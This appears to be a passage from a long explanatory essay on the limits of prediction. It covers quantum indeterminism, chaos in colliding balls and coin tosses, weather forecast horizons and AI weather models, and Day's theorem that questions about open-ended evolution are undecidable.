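Critics objected that this second assumption requires more than free choice. The assumption also rules out theories in which a measurement instantly affects hidden facts somewhere else. The result is therefore strong evidence that no better forecast is possible only for someone who accepts both assumptions. The result also concerns a forecaster who already knows the complete quantum state of the system. Nobody knows that state for a cell, so biologists could improve their forecasts a great deal before reaching this limit.

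In Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides their movement. The theory avoids the Colbeck and Renner result because it allows instant influences. In the simplest case, a single wave meets a barrier, and the proton gets through if it starts close enough to the front of the wave. Laplace's being would know the proton's starting position and could predict whether it crosses.

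People in a Bohmian world could still predict no better than the usual quantum odds allow, because the theory normally assumes that particles' positions within their waves follow those odds. If they do, nobody can learn a proton's position more accurately than the odds allow without changing its wave, and therefore its later movement. A superintelligence made of the same kinds of particles would face the same limit, even if it knew that Bohm's theory was true.

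On the many-worlds view, a predictor could in principle calculate every branch, including those where a quantum event causes a mutation and those where it doesn't. But it cannot predict which result it will see, because it will have successors in both kinds of branch. It can only give each result a weight equal to its ordinary quantum probability.

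## Colliding balls: how an atom-sized uncertainty becomes visible

Collisions can magnify the effect of a tiny event, much as copying spreads a change in DNA. Stamos suggested that this happens among the water molecules around DNA, but the magnification is much easier to calculate for balls.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Many pinball tables have three round bumpers near the top. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) models them as three disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gap between any two is 5 cm. The ball bounces perfectly and never slows down. How many bounces ahead could anyone predict its path?

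Imagine two balls that set off in exactly the same direction, with a very small gap between their paths. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points where its surface faces slightly different ways. For a nearly head-on hit, the difference in angle (in radians) is the gap divided by the disk's radius, R. A bounce doubles that difference, and the balls then move apart as they travel the distance L to the next disk:

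new gap = (2L / R) × old gap

With L = 5 cm and R = 2 cm, the gap grows fivefold at every bounce. Off-centre hits and longer flights make it grow faster.

Suppose the gap starts at about 10^-10 metres, the width of an atom. After six bounces it is still less than two thousandths of a millimetre. After ten it is about 1 millimetre, and after twelve it is 2.4 centimetres. If one ball then hits the next disk in the middle, the other misses it.

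As with the planets, better measurement extends the forecast very slowly:

| Uncertainty in the ball's starting position | Bounces until it reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.0001 millimetres | 7.6 |
| 10^-10 metres (an atom's width) | 11.9 |
| 10^-13 metres | 16.2 |
| 10^-17 metres | 21.9 |

Measuring a thousand times more finely than an atom's width would therefore buy only about four more bounces.

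An atom's width is a sensible practical limit, because the pinball and the disks consist of atoms and have no smooth edges on a finer scale. Heninger instead attributes this limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which narrowing the uncertainty in an object's position beyond a certain point widens the uncertainty in its momentum (its mass times its velocity). But for something as heavy as a pinball, the quantum limit is far smaller than an atom. Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and Classical Mechanics*, puts it at around 10^-17 metres for everyday objects, which would allow about 22 bounces instead of 12.

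Heninger also assumes that the ball's starting speed and direction are known exactly, so a real forecast would be harder. Replacing the ordinary calculation with a quantum one doesn't help. In quantum theory the ball is a small packet of waves, which widens with each bounce as fast as the gap between the two imagined balls. Eventually the wave covers the whole table, and the theory gives only the odds of finding the ball in each place.

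Heninger meant the example to show a limit on any intelligence. A reviewer in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* accepted the mathematics but rejected that conclusion, because controlling a ball is different from predicting it.

### Eight collisions between billiard balls

In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) start from the smallest uncertainty quantum theory allows. They imagine a gas of billiard balls with radius r, mass m and average speed v, which travel an average distance l between collisions.

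The direction in which two balls rebound depends on how far off-centre they hit. Suppose each ball's sideways position is uncertain by a width a. By Heisenberg's principle, its sideways speed is then uncertain by at least ħ/(2am), where ħ is a constant of nature, about 1.05 × 10^-34 in standard units. The flight lasts for a time l/v, so the uncertain speed adds a sideways drift of ħl/(2amv). For two balls together:

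starting uncertainty = √2 × (a + ħl / (2amv))

Reducing a increases the drift, so the best compromise is a = √(ħl / (2mv)). For a 0.16 kg ball that moves at 1 metre per second and travels 1 metre between collisions, this gives a starting uncertainty of 5.1 × 10^-17 metres, about half a millionth of an atom's width.

Each collision then multiplies the uncertainty by 1 + 2l/r. The 2l/r is the same factor as in the pinball calculation, and the 1 accounts for the gap already between the paths when the balls hit. For balls with a radius of 0.029 metres, the uncertainty grows 70-fold per collision, compared with fivefold for the pinball. The growth is faster because billiard balls travel much further between collisions relative to their size.

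Once the uncertainty is as large as a ball's radius, it is unclear which ball will be hit next. Albrecht and Phillips count the number of collisions, n, needed to reach that point:

5.1 × 10^-17 × 70^n = 0.029

n = ln(0.029 / (5.1 × 10^-17)) / ln(70) = 34.0 / 4.25 = 8.0

They did the same for three other systems:

| System | Starting uncertainty (metres) | Growth per collision | Collisions before quantum uncertainty dominates |
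|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper cars | 3.4 × 10^-18 | 5 | 25 |
| Billiard balls | 5.1 × 10^-17 | 70 | 8 |
| Water at body temperature | 1.3 × 10^-10 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Nitrogen, the main gas in air | 2.9 × 10^-9 | about 4,250 | −0.3 |

Collision counts of 0.6 or below zero are impossible. They show that the formula doesn't apply here, because the quantum uncertainty is already about as large as a molecule, or larger, before the first collision. In nitrogen, it starts at about 18 times a molecule's radius.

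### How rough the numbers are

Physicists disagree about the growth factor. Steane (2023), in *Irreversible behaviour of a gas owing to Unruh radiation*, derives 2l/r, while Palmer (2025), in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will*, uses l/r. Givental argues that the effective factor for a gas is several times smaller than even l divided by a molecule's diameter, partly because some flights are much shorter than average. The number of collisions needed changes much less than the factor does. For billiards, halving the factor from 70 to 35 raises the number from 8 to about 10, and cutting it to 10 raises the number to about 15.

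Friction is a bigger problem for the billiards example. Real balls slow down and stop, so a player would rarely see eight collisions in a row with a metre of travel between them. The water result has a different weakness, because molecules in a liquid constantly attract and repel their neighbours and so are not much like hard balls that fly freely between collisions.

The count also leaves out every disturbance that isn't quantum. The physicist Michael Berry calculated that the gravity of people standing near a billiard table would matter after six or seven collisions, according to Gizmodo's *The Physical Limit of Trick Shots in Billiards*. Palmer reports that Berry also found that after about 50 collisions, the pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would make a ball's direction completely uncertain. A forecaster could in principle keep track of the bystanders,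 but on the usual account of quantum theory, nothing similar could remove the quantum uncertainty.

Givental goes further and argues that there may be no exact path to predict. Givental simulated a ball bouncing around a square table 4 metres wide with a fixed disk of radius 1 metre in the middle, then enlarged the disk by 10^-35 metres and ran the simulation again from the same start. At 20 metres per second, the two paths visibly separated after about nine seconds, between the 29th and 30th bounces off the disk. If lengths smaller than 10^-35 metres have no physical meaning, both disks describe the same real disk equally well, yet they lead to different paths. Even Laplace's being would then have no exact starting state to work from.

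Palmer uses a similar calculation about billiard balls to defend determinism. He supposes that details below 10^-35 metres become fixed only when they are about to affect something larger. This is a conjecture, because nobody has tested physics at anything like that scale.

For gases, the practical conclusion doesn't depend on who is right. Steane considered the faint disturbances that quantum theory predicts when molecules accelerate during a collision. One of these changes a nitrogen molecule's direction by about 3 × 10^-53 radians, but after 34 collisions, which take about a nanosecond, it has made the molecule's motion unpredictable. Steane notes that many larger effects do this sooner. An exact forecast of air molecules therefore fails almost immediately, although an engineer can still predict the pressure in a tyre.

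### Does every useful probability come from quantum chance?

Albrecht and Phillips dispute Laplace's view that chance is a matter of ignorance. They argue that whenever probabilities successfully describe physical events, the randomness comes from quantum uncertainty that collisions and similar processes have magnified. In their view, ordinary probabilities are convenient estimates of quantum ones that would be too hard to calculate. Their claim does not cover a scientist's confidence in a theory, which they regard as a state of mind.

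Albrecht and Phillips's main example is a coin toss, which they trace back to the nerves of the person tossing the coin. The timing of nerve signals varies by about a millisecond, possibly because water molecules jostle the proteins that let electrical charge in and out of nerve cells. If the motion of the water is a matter of quantum chance, so is the timing of the toss. *Without in Any Way Disturbing the System* (2019) gives the more usual view, that an ordinary chain of causes connects each toss to its result even though nobody can follow it.

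To see whether a millisecond is enough, they assume that the hand moves upwards at 5 metres per second and that the flick adds another 5. The uncertainty in the times of the flick and the catch then changes the length of the flight by about 0.7 milliseconds. They also assume that the coin is 1 cm across, and calculate from its size and the speed of the flick that it spins 637 times per second. In 0.7 milliseconds it makes nearly half a turn, about enough to swap heads and tails.

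These inputs are unrealistic. A coin that left the hand at 10 metres per second would rise about five metres. Chandra (2020), in *Can One Hear the Fate of a Coin?*, measured the spin of about 200 tosses from the coin's ringing and found about 55 turns per second. At that rate, 0.7 milliseconds is only 0.04 of a turn, which would change the result of about 8 per cent of tosses. The force of the flick also varies, perhaps because of the same molecular noise, but Albrecht and Phillips didn't include that. They present the calculation only as an argument that a quantum origin is plausible.

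Even if quantum chance decides some coin tosses, the odds can be explained without it. *Coin Toss Randomness* (2021) describes a result by the mathematician Joseph Keller: when a coin moves fast enough, half of the possible starting speeds lead to heads and half to tails. Any smooth spread of speeds therefore gives roughly even odds, whatever causes the spread. Without a spread, the outcome is predictable. *FAQBism* (2018) mentions a machine that tosses a coin so precisely that it always lands heads.

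Ordinary mechanics can also predict small departures from even odds. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery calculated that the wobble in a typical toss should make a coin land on the side it started on about 51 per cent of the time. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 350,757 tosses by 48 people. The coins landed on the starting side 50.8 per cent of the time, though individual people's results ranged from 48.7 to 60.1 per cent.

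### Betting on the digits of pi

Albrecht and Phillips acknowledge that a single useful probability with no quantum source would refute their claim. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested a bet on the millionth digit of pi as an example. That digit is a fixed mathematical fact, but someone who doesn't know it can sensibly give each possible digit a one-in-ten chance.

Albrecht and Phillips answer that the randomness lies in choosing which digit to bet on. Someone who knew enough digits could pick only positions where the digit is 1 and win every time. The bet is fair only if the choice of position has nothing to do with the digit there. People ensure this by choosing with something like a roulette wheel or their own brains, and Albrecht and Phillips say both depend on quantum noise.

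This explains well why a bet on one chosen digit is fair, but some bets involve no such choice. In the first million decimal places of pi, each digit appears between 99,548 and 100,359 times. Someone who bet on 7 at each place in order would win about one time in ten, though nothing in that procedure is random. Albrecht and Phillips could reply that a human brain still had to pick the number 7 and the rule. But the same reply would work against any counterexample, because someone always has to set up the bet, so their claim is much harder to refute than they suggest.

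Their calculations better support a narrower claim, that quantum uncertainty is large enough to account for the randomness of colliding molecules.

### Noise in flasks and in computers

In an evolution experiment with living things, this kind of noise can enter wherever collisions or heat determine what happens. When someone transfers 1 per cent of Lenski's bacteria to a new flask, a mutant that exists as a single cell has about a 1 in 100 chance of being included. Whether it is depends partly on where the liquid has carried it, and water molecules constantly push it about. Collisions also affect which molecule reaches the DNA-copying enzyme next. The water estimate therefore makes Stamos's suggestion more plausible, but it doesn't show how many mutations arise that way.

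A forecaster with the best description of the flask that quantum theory permits probably could not predict which mutants get through. The odds would still be 1 in 100 even if every collision followed fixed rules.

Engineers build digital hardware to suppress such noise. A simple circuit might treat any voltage near 0 as a 0 and any voltage near 1 volt as a 1. If noise raises a 0 to 0.1 volts, the next component still reads it as a 0 and outputs a clean 0. A working logic circuit thus removes the kind of small error that a pinball's bounce makes five times larger. Only a disturbance large enough to turn a 0 into a 1 changes the computation, and engineers try to make such disturbances very rare.

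Albrecht and Phillips accept that such a machine could keep quantum noise out. They describe a well-engineered computer that simulates a gas of billiard balls. The simulated collisions may be as chaotic as real ones, but the starting numbers determine their outcomes. Quantum chance could have influenced only the choice of those numbers.

For a run of Avida, that would mean the choice of seed and other settings. Quantum chance could enter later only if the hardware made an error or the program received outside input, such as readings from a robot's sensors.

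## The weather: a forecast limit that better measurement may not remove

An exact forecast of air molecules fails within about a nanosecond, but meteorologists can often predict a storm several days ahead because it depends mainly on broad patterns of wind, pressure and temperature. Those patterns are also chaotic. Each tenfold improvement in measurement extends a forecast of the planets' motion by the same amount of time, but successive improvements may extend a weather forecast by less and less, so that it never reaches beyond a few weeks.

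### Lorenz's two results

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three simple equations with chaotic solutions. Small errors grow in this system, but a forecaster can still predict as far ahead as they like by making the starting error small enough.

In 1969 Lorenz studied a flow with eddies of many sizes and concluded that two nearly identical states would become as different as two random ones within a certain time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that Lorenz had this result in mind in 1972, when he asked whether a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

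The reason is that small eddies change faster than large ones. Lorenz noted that errors in forecasts of large low-pressure systems double about every three days. Errors in forecasts of individual clouds double faster, and those for the turbulence beneath the clouds double faster still. An error that starts in the smallest eddies soon makes them unpredictable, then spreads to eddies twice as wide, and so on up to whole weather systems.

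In the standard theory of turbulence, the air in an eddy half as wide moves about 0.79 times as fast. It has half as far to go, so one turn takes 0.5 / 0.79 = 0.63 times as long. Suppose an error needs about one turn to spread to eddies of the next size up, and call the last and slowest of these steps T. The step before it takes 0.63T, the one before that 0.40T, and the total is:

T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + ...) = T / (1 − 0.63) = 2.7T

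The total never exceeds 2.7T, however many smaller sizes we add. The table assumes that the largest weather systems are 1,000 km across and uses five days for T as an illustration.

| Size of the eddies where the error starts | Time until it reaches the largest systems |
|---|---|
| 500 km | 5.0 days |
| 250 km | 8.1 days |
| 125 km | 10.1 days |
| 1 km | 13.4 days |
| 1 metre | 13.5 days |
| 1 millimetre | 13.5 days |

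Accurately measuring every eddy down to a metre across, instead of a kilometre, would extend the forecast by about three hours. Measuring down to a millimetre would add another two minutes.

According to the University of Oxford's *Why do weather forecasts go wrong?*, the series stops at around a millimetre because the stickiness of air smooths out anything smaller. Ordinary chaos should take over below that size, so strictly speaking the forecast horizon is not finite. But the smallest eddies in this example turn in less than half a second, so measuring them a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only a few seconds.

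The calculation also assumes errors in the smallest eddies all over the world, so it doesn't show that one butterfly can change the weather everywhere. The University of Oxford points out that even at the speed of sound, a disturbance in Australia would take more than half a day to reach Manchester.

Only a forecaster with no starting error, such as Laplace's being, would escape this limit. On the usual account of quantum theory, collisions between molecules mean there is always some error.

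### How firmly the limit is established

Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, have the property Lorenz described. The sum also depends on how the wind's energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. Aircraft measurements fit the theory for patterns smaller than about 400 km. In larger patterns, energy rises more steeply with size, and eddies of different sizes should take about the same time to turn. The factor of 0.63 then becomes 1, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ... grows without limit. The finite horizon therefore depends on the smaller eddies, and the first rows of the table are the least reliable.

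The best evidence comes from detailed simulations. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran a physics-based model called ICON from several almost identical starting states. When the starting differences were a thousandth of the uncertainty in today's measurements, the energy of those differences grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. After two days the growth slowed to about one doubling a day.

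The researchers then varied the size of the starting differences. Reducing them to a tenth of today's uncertainty steadily extended how far ahead the weather could be forecast. Further reductions helped less and less, and the limit levelled off at 12 to 13 days. That figure depends on how much error a user will tolerate. It also comes from a single starting date and from versions of ICON too coarse to simulate individual storm clouds.

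*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) lists simulations with somewhat longer limits, about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) traces the origin of the familiar two-week figure to a 1960s model of the atmosphere, rather than to Lorenz's 1969 paper. Errors in that model doubled every five days, which means they would grow about sevenfold in two weeks.

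### Why butterflies hardly matter yet

The more ordinary problem with today's forecasts is that meteorologists don't know the large weather patterns accurately enough. "Actual butterflies don't matter for forecasts," the atmospheric scientist Dale Durran said in the University of Washington's *For weather forecasting precise observations matter more than butterflies* (2016).

Durran and Gingrich (2014), in *Atmospheric Predictability*, used an improved version of Lorenz's 1969 model and found that errors spread from large eddies to small ones even faster than from small to large. A slight error in a large pattern therefore soon ruins the forecast of the small eddies, and the errors then spread back to larger scales.

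Large patterns also contain far more energy than small ones, so a tiny percentage error in them is large in absolute terms. In the model, an error with 0.2 per cent of the wind's energy at a scale of 400 km harmed the forecast as much as getting the winds at 10 km completely wrong. If butterflies made the forecast of every 10-centimetre gust completely wrong, the harm would match that from an error of a billionth of one per cent at 400 km, although this calculation stretches the model far beyond the scales it suits.

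When Durran and Gingrich removed every starting error smaller than 400 km, the errors from six hours onwards were almost unchanged. Lorenz had reported a similar result in 1969, but most later researchers overlooked it.

The model leaves out storm clouds, where small errors grow fastest, so it may understate how much those errors matter. But Selz and Craig reach a compatible conclusion, that the butterfly effect becomes the main problem only when starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Until then, better measurements of the large patterns should keep extending forecasts.

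### Quantum noise from sunlight

Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth tried to find the limit without assuming anything about how small errors grow. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes their argument. If a sealed atmosphere followed fixed rules, someone who knew its starting state perfectly could forecast it for ever. But the real atmosphere absorbs sunlight, and each photon arrives with a random phase (its position in the cycle of a wave), which nobody can determine in advance. This adds quantum-scale noise, which first destroys information about the smallest motions and eventually affects motions of every size.

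Zhang and Toth propose that the weather can no longer be predicted once incoming sunlight has replaced all the energy in the atmosphere. They estimate from measurements of that energy and of the radiation entering and leaving the atmosphere that skilful forecasts could reach at most 129 days ahead, give or take seven.

This limit is much weaker than Lorenz's, and the two are compatible. If small errors spread to larger scales as fast as Lorenz thought, noise from sunlight would ruin a forecast within weeks, long before new energy had replaced the old. The link between energy and information is questionable. A whirlpool below a bridge can stay in place for months although its water and energy are replaced every few seconds. Toth says the idea came "intuitively", and the figure of 129 days depends on that intuition being right.

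### What AI has changed

AI weather models are neural networks that learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. Given the state of the atmosphere, a typical model predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, then uses that prediction as the next starting point. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models have outperformed the best physics-based ones for forecasts of up to 10 days, and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

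These forecasts still fall within the proposed limits. Vonich and Hakim went further by changing the starting conditions with hindsight. They took GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, and 732 starting times in 2020. For each one they repeated these steps:

1. Run a forecast and compare it with what the weather actually did.
2. Calculate how a small change to each starting value would affect the error.
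3. Adjust all the starting values slightly to reduce the error, and run the forecast again.

The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, adjusted to match 32 days of weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the weather that followed. But Vonich and Hakim argued that such starting conditions should not exist if the atmosphere were unpredictable beyond two weeks.

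The adjustments may have corrected GraphCast's own mistakes as well as errors in the measurements. When the researchers gave the same adjusted starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), strengthened that explanation. It left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each period of weather. Over ten days this reduced the error by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent from adjusting the starting conditions. Adjusting the model separately for each day of the forecast reduced the error by 87 per cent. If changing the model works about as well as changing the starting conditions, a good fit can't show that the new starting conditions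 are closer to the truth. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit.

### Models without butterflies

Selz and Craig also tested six AI models with very small starting differences, and none reproduced the butterfly effect properly. In some, including Pangu-Weather, small differences grew no faster than large ones, so better measurements could apparently extend forecasts without limit. Others, including GraphCast, showed fast early growth and signs of a limit, but the growth came from numerical noise, such as rounding errors, and had no connection with rain. In two models, the fast growth disappeared when they ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

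Chen and colleagues examined four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts, and concluded that these also reproduce rapid early growth poorly. The clearest failure was in NeuralGCM, where small-scale differences started more than ten times too weak and stayed too weak. In the other three, small-scale differences started near their maximum, so they had little room to grow.

A model can forecast well without reproducing the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute this to coarse training data, which leave out small, fast motions. A model can learn the average effect of those motions on large patterns without learning how they make errors grow.

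They tested this on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than networks given everything. Only networks with complete or nearly complete data showed error growth like the butterfly effect. Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time had useful skill for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version had more butterfly-like error growth but only 2.0 days of skill. Part of that drop may be because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, and each step adds errors.

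Researchers look for the limit by repeatedly shrinking the starting error in a model and checking whether the forecast stays accurate for longer each time. A model that lacks fast growth of small-scale errors will show no limit, whether or not the atmosphere has one. A model with rounding noise will show a limit, but one that depends on the computer. Accurate ten-day forecasts don't show whether the atmosphere has a limit, because both sides agree that such forecasts are possible.

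Vonich and Hakim's best reply was that their forecasts matched real weather, not just another run of the same model. That would be strong evidence if the forecasts had used only information available at the start. An AI model that repeatedly predicted individual storms 30 days ahead in real time would refute a two-week limit, even if nobody could find a butterfly effect in the model.

### Why climate is still predictable

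Forecasters can give odds as well as a single prediction. Weather centres typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and if 35 of them produce rain, the chance of rain is roughly 70 per cent. As the forecasts spread apart, these odds approach the long-run averages for the time of year.

Those averages are part of the climate. Lutsko (2019) notes in *Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?* that long after daily forecasts have lost all skill, we can still safely predict that summer will be warmer than winter.

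Suppose July days in some town typically differ from the July average by 4°C, and the weather changes enough every three days to count as an independent draw. A month then has about ten draws, and chance typically shifts its average by 4 / √10, or about 1.3°C. If July is normally 15°C warmer than January, a July will almost never be colder than a January. Over 30 Julys, chance shifts the average by only about 0.2°C, so even a 1°C change in the climate would be easy to detect.

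This works only if whatever sets the average is steady or predictable. The Earth's tilt is predictable, but future greenhouse gas emissions depend on what people do, so climate scientists forecast what would happen under various levels of emissions. The starting state must also stop mattering. If the same sunlight could sustain either an icy or an ice-free climate, a small early difference might determine which one the planet ended up in.

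A forecaster also needs a model that responds correctly when conditions change. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that simple AI models with missing variables have failed to do this, so a model that forecasts next week's weather well may still forecast the climate badly.

Finally, the range of possible states must stay much the same. A future July will still have warm days, cool days, rain and sunshine. Open-ended evolution may fail to meet this condition, because new forms change what can succeed next. In Tierra, for example, social programs made cheaters possible.

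## Proofs that some questions about open-ended evolution have no general answer

Most of the forecasts described so far fail because the forecaster lacks information. In *Computability, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and an inherent limit*, the mathematical biologist Troy Day (2011) proved that some kinds of question about the long-term future can have no general answer, even for a biologist who has all the information, including a perfect rule for working out each generation from the one before.

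Day uses the example of whether the influenza strain that caused the 1918 pandemic could ever cause another one. A simple model, of a kind Day calls closed, might record only how many of 1,000 people have each of two strains. That gives 501,501 possible states. If the model follows fixed rules, it must return to an earlier state within 501,501 steps, and from then on it repeats the same cycle forever. A biologist can run it until it repeats and check whether the pandemic happened along the way.

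Real influenza has far more possible forms. The smallest of its eight gene segments has about 800 letters, which allows 4^800 different sequences, or about 10^400 times the number of atoms in the universe. Day therefore treats the possibilities as infinite, and calls evolution open-ended if the population never returns to an earlier state. Waiting for a repeat no longer works, because even if the 1918 strain hasn't returned after a billion generations, it might still return in the next.

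### Day's theorem

The proof starts by giving every possible state of the population a whole number. DNA sequences are easy to number by length and then alphabetically: A is 1, C is 2, G is 3, T is 4, AA is 5, AC is 6 and so on. A population of limited size is a finite collection of sequences, and a similar list can number the collections. (Day uses prime numbers instead, in a way that accidentally gives C and CA the same number. This is easy to repair and doesn't affect the theorem.)

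Evolution then becomes a series of whole numbers:

E(n + 1) = G(E(n))

Here E(n) is the number assigned to the population's state in generation n, and G is the rule that gives the next state. Day assumes that G is computable, meaning that a computer following the rule always finishes and gets the right answer.

The question of whether the population will ever reach a given state x is decidable if a single procedure answers it correctly for every x. Day proved that it is decidable if and only if there is a computable way to renumber the states so that each generation's state has a higher number than the last. Day calls evolution progressive when such a numbering exists.

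The proof has two halves. First, suppose that a rising numbering exists and that x has the number 50. A forecaster can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model until the population's number is 50 or more. The number rises by at least one each generation, so this takes at most 50 generations.
2. If x has appeared by then, the answer is yes.
3. If it hasn't, the answer is no, because the number never comes back down.

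For the other half, suppose that a forecaster has a procedure that always gives the right answer. The forecaster goes through the states in their original order and applies it to each one. A state that the population never reaches gets the next unused odd number. For a state that it does reach, the forecaster runs the model to find out when, and doubles the number of that generation. Suppose the population passes through states 3, 1 and 6 in its first three generations and never reaches 2, 4 or 5:

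| Original number | Generation in which the population reaches it | New number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | never | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | never | 3 |
| 5 | never | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 |

Under the new numbering the population goes 2, 4, 6 and keeps rising, so its evolution is progressive.

"Progressive" has an unusual meaning here. The new number is little more than a date, and Day accepts that it may not correspond to fitness, size, complexity or anything else that biologists would recognise. Evolution also does not count as progressive just because some familiar quantity never falls. Average fitness could stay level while the population passed through an endless series of different states, and a forecaster might wait for ever for fitness to exceed a certain value.

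### A list of programs that halt

Day's appendix proves that some computable processes are not progressive. If all computable processes were progressive, the theorem would be of little interest. The proof uses an idea that also works as a toy model.

Number all possible computer programs P1, P2, P3 and so on. In round one, run P1 for one step. In round two, run P1 and P2 for two steps each. In round three, run the first three programs for three steps each, and continue in the same way. Whenever a program halts for the first time, add it to a list. The first five programs might behave like this:

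| Program | Steps before it halts | Round in which it joins the list |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 4 | 4 |
| P2 | never halts | never |
| P3 | 2 | 3 |
| P4 | 9 | 9 |
| P5 | 1 | 5 |

We can treat the newest program on the list as the current state of a population. If we leave out P6 and later programs, the population's states are P3, P1, P5 and P4, in that order. Each step is computable because a computer can restart the search, run it until it finds the current program, and then continue to the next. There is always a next one, because infinitely many programs halt. No program joins the list twice, so the process is open-ended by Day's definition.

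P2 will appear only if it halts. A procedure that could determine for every program whether it will ever appear would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can.

Turing's result follows from a contradiction. Suppose a checking program could always correctly determine whether a program would halt on a given input. Someone could then write a second program that reads the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the answer is yes, the second program runs forever, and if the answer is no, it halts. Given its own text, the second program would therefore halt if and only if it didn't halt, which is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

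If a program eventually appears, a forecaster can confirm this by waiting, but no amount of waiting can confirm that a program will never appear. Day says the problem lies in predicting "the places that evolution does not go".

The answer also depends on what counts as a state. Suppose the state is the whole list so far, not only its newest member. The list gets longer at every step, so this process is progressive. A forecaster can decide whether a particular complete list will ever occur by running the process until the list is longer than that one. Whether P2 will ever join is still undecidable, because it could join a list of any length.

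Influenza raises the same difficulty. Day treats a new pandemic of the 1918 strain as a single state, but an unlimited number of possible states would include such a pandemic, since other strains could be circulating too. So even if influenza evolution were progressive, the theorem would not guarantee an answer to Day's original question.

### What the theorem leaves predictable

Undecidability applies to a whole class of questions, and the theorem shows that no single method works for every state. Each question still has a true answer, and someone might prove it from the details of the model, just as anyone can see that a program will never halt if its only instruction is to repeat itself. Day's claim that the influenza question is "unanswerable" unless evolution is progressive is therefore too strong.

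Any particular theory must still leave some questions unanswered. Suppose biologists had a reliable set of axioms from which they could prove every true statement of the form "the population never reaches state x". A forecaster could then run the model while searching through all possible proofs, and eventually either the model would reach state x or the search would find a proof that it never does. This can't work if the question is undecidable, so some true statements of this kind must have no proof from those axioms. Day's result is closely related to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list is enough to prove every truth about whole numbers.

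The theorem doesn't apply to forecasts with a deadline. Anyone with the model can find out whether a strain will return within a hundred generations by running the model for that long. The theorem also can't be evidence that step-by-step prediction fails, because it assumes that each step can be predicted perfectly.

The theorem concerns only predictions deduced from a model, so it also doesn't cover predictions from experience. Doctors expect bacteria to evolve resistance to a new antibiotic because bacteria have done so many times before. Day calls this an inductive prediction. Evolution might also be progressive under a particular pressure, such as a drug, even if it isn't progressive overall.

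Chance makes the theorem harder to apply. In the version with random events, Day asks whether a state ever has any chance of occurring. But if mutation can turn any sequence into any other, every state has some tiny chance, and the answer is always yes. Counting only states whose chance exceeds some threshold would avoid this problem, and Day conjectured that the theorem would still hold in that case.

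The largest idealisation in these proofs is that they treat the system as infinite. Real populations and computers are finite, so if they follow fixed rules, a forecaster could in principle run a model until it repeats an earlier state. This might take far too long, because a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Day answers with a second version of the theorem, for finite systems. In this version, a question is decidable only if the time needed to answer it has a limit that doesn't depend on the system's number of states. Waiting for a repeat fails this test, because a larger system may take longer to repeat. Under this stricter definition, the link between decidability and progressive evolution still holds. For a finite world, then, the theorem concerns how the work of forecasting grows with the number of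 states, and doesn't show that forecasting is impossible in principle.

### Does open-ended evolution require undecidability?

Day didn't show whether life's evolution is progressive. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues linked open-endedness to undecidability more directly, arguing that a demanding kind of open-endedness can occur only if the times of future adaptations are undecidable.

Their definition depends on a measure of complexity. A system is open-ended if, whatever its complexity now, it will be more complex at some later time. This condition is too weak, because on many measures a program that just counts 1, 2, 3 and so on would meet it. Strong open-ended evolution also requires that complexity not fall back significantly.

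The choice of complexity measure matters a great deal because the best-known one, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, gives pure noise the highest possible score. A short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints a million random coin tosses must be about as long as the record of the tosses. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues instead used three measures that give noise a low score. One of them, sophistication, divides a short description of an object into its structure and its random details, and counts only the structure. For the coin tosses, the structure is little more than the instruction "print the following".

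They define a system as adapted at a given time if a sufficiently short program could compute the environment from the system's state. A simple example is an animal whose internal state shows where to find food. They then prove that if the adapted states show strong open-ended evolution on these measures, no program can compute when adaptation occurs.

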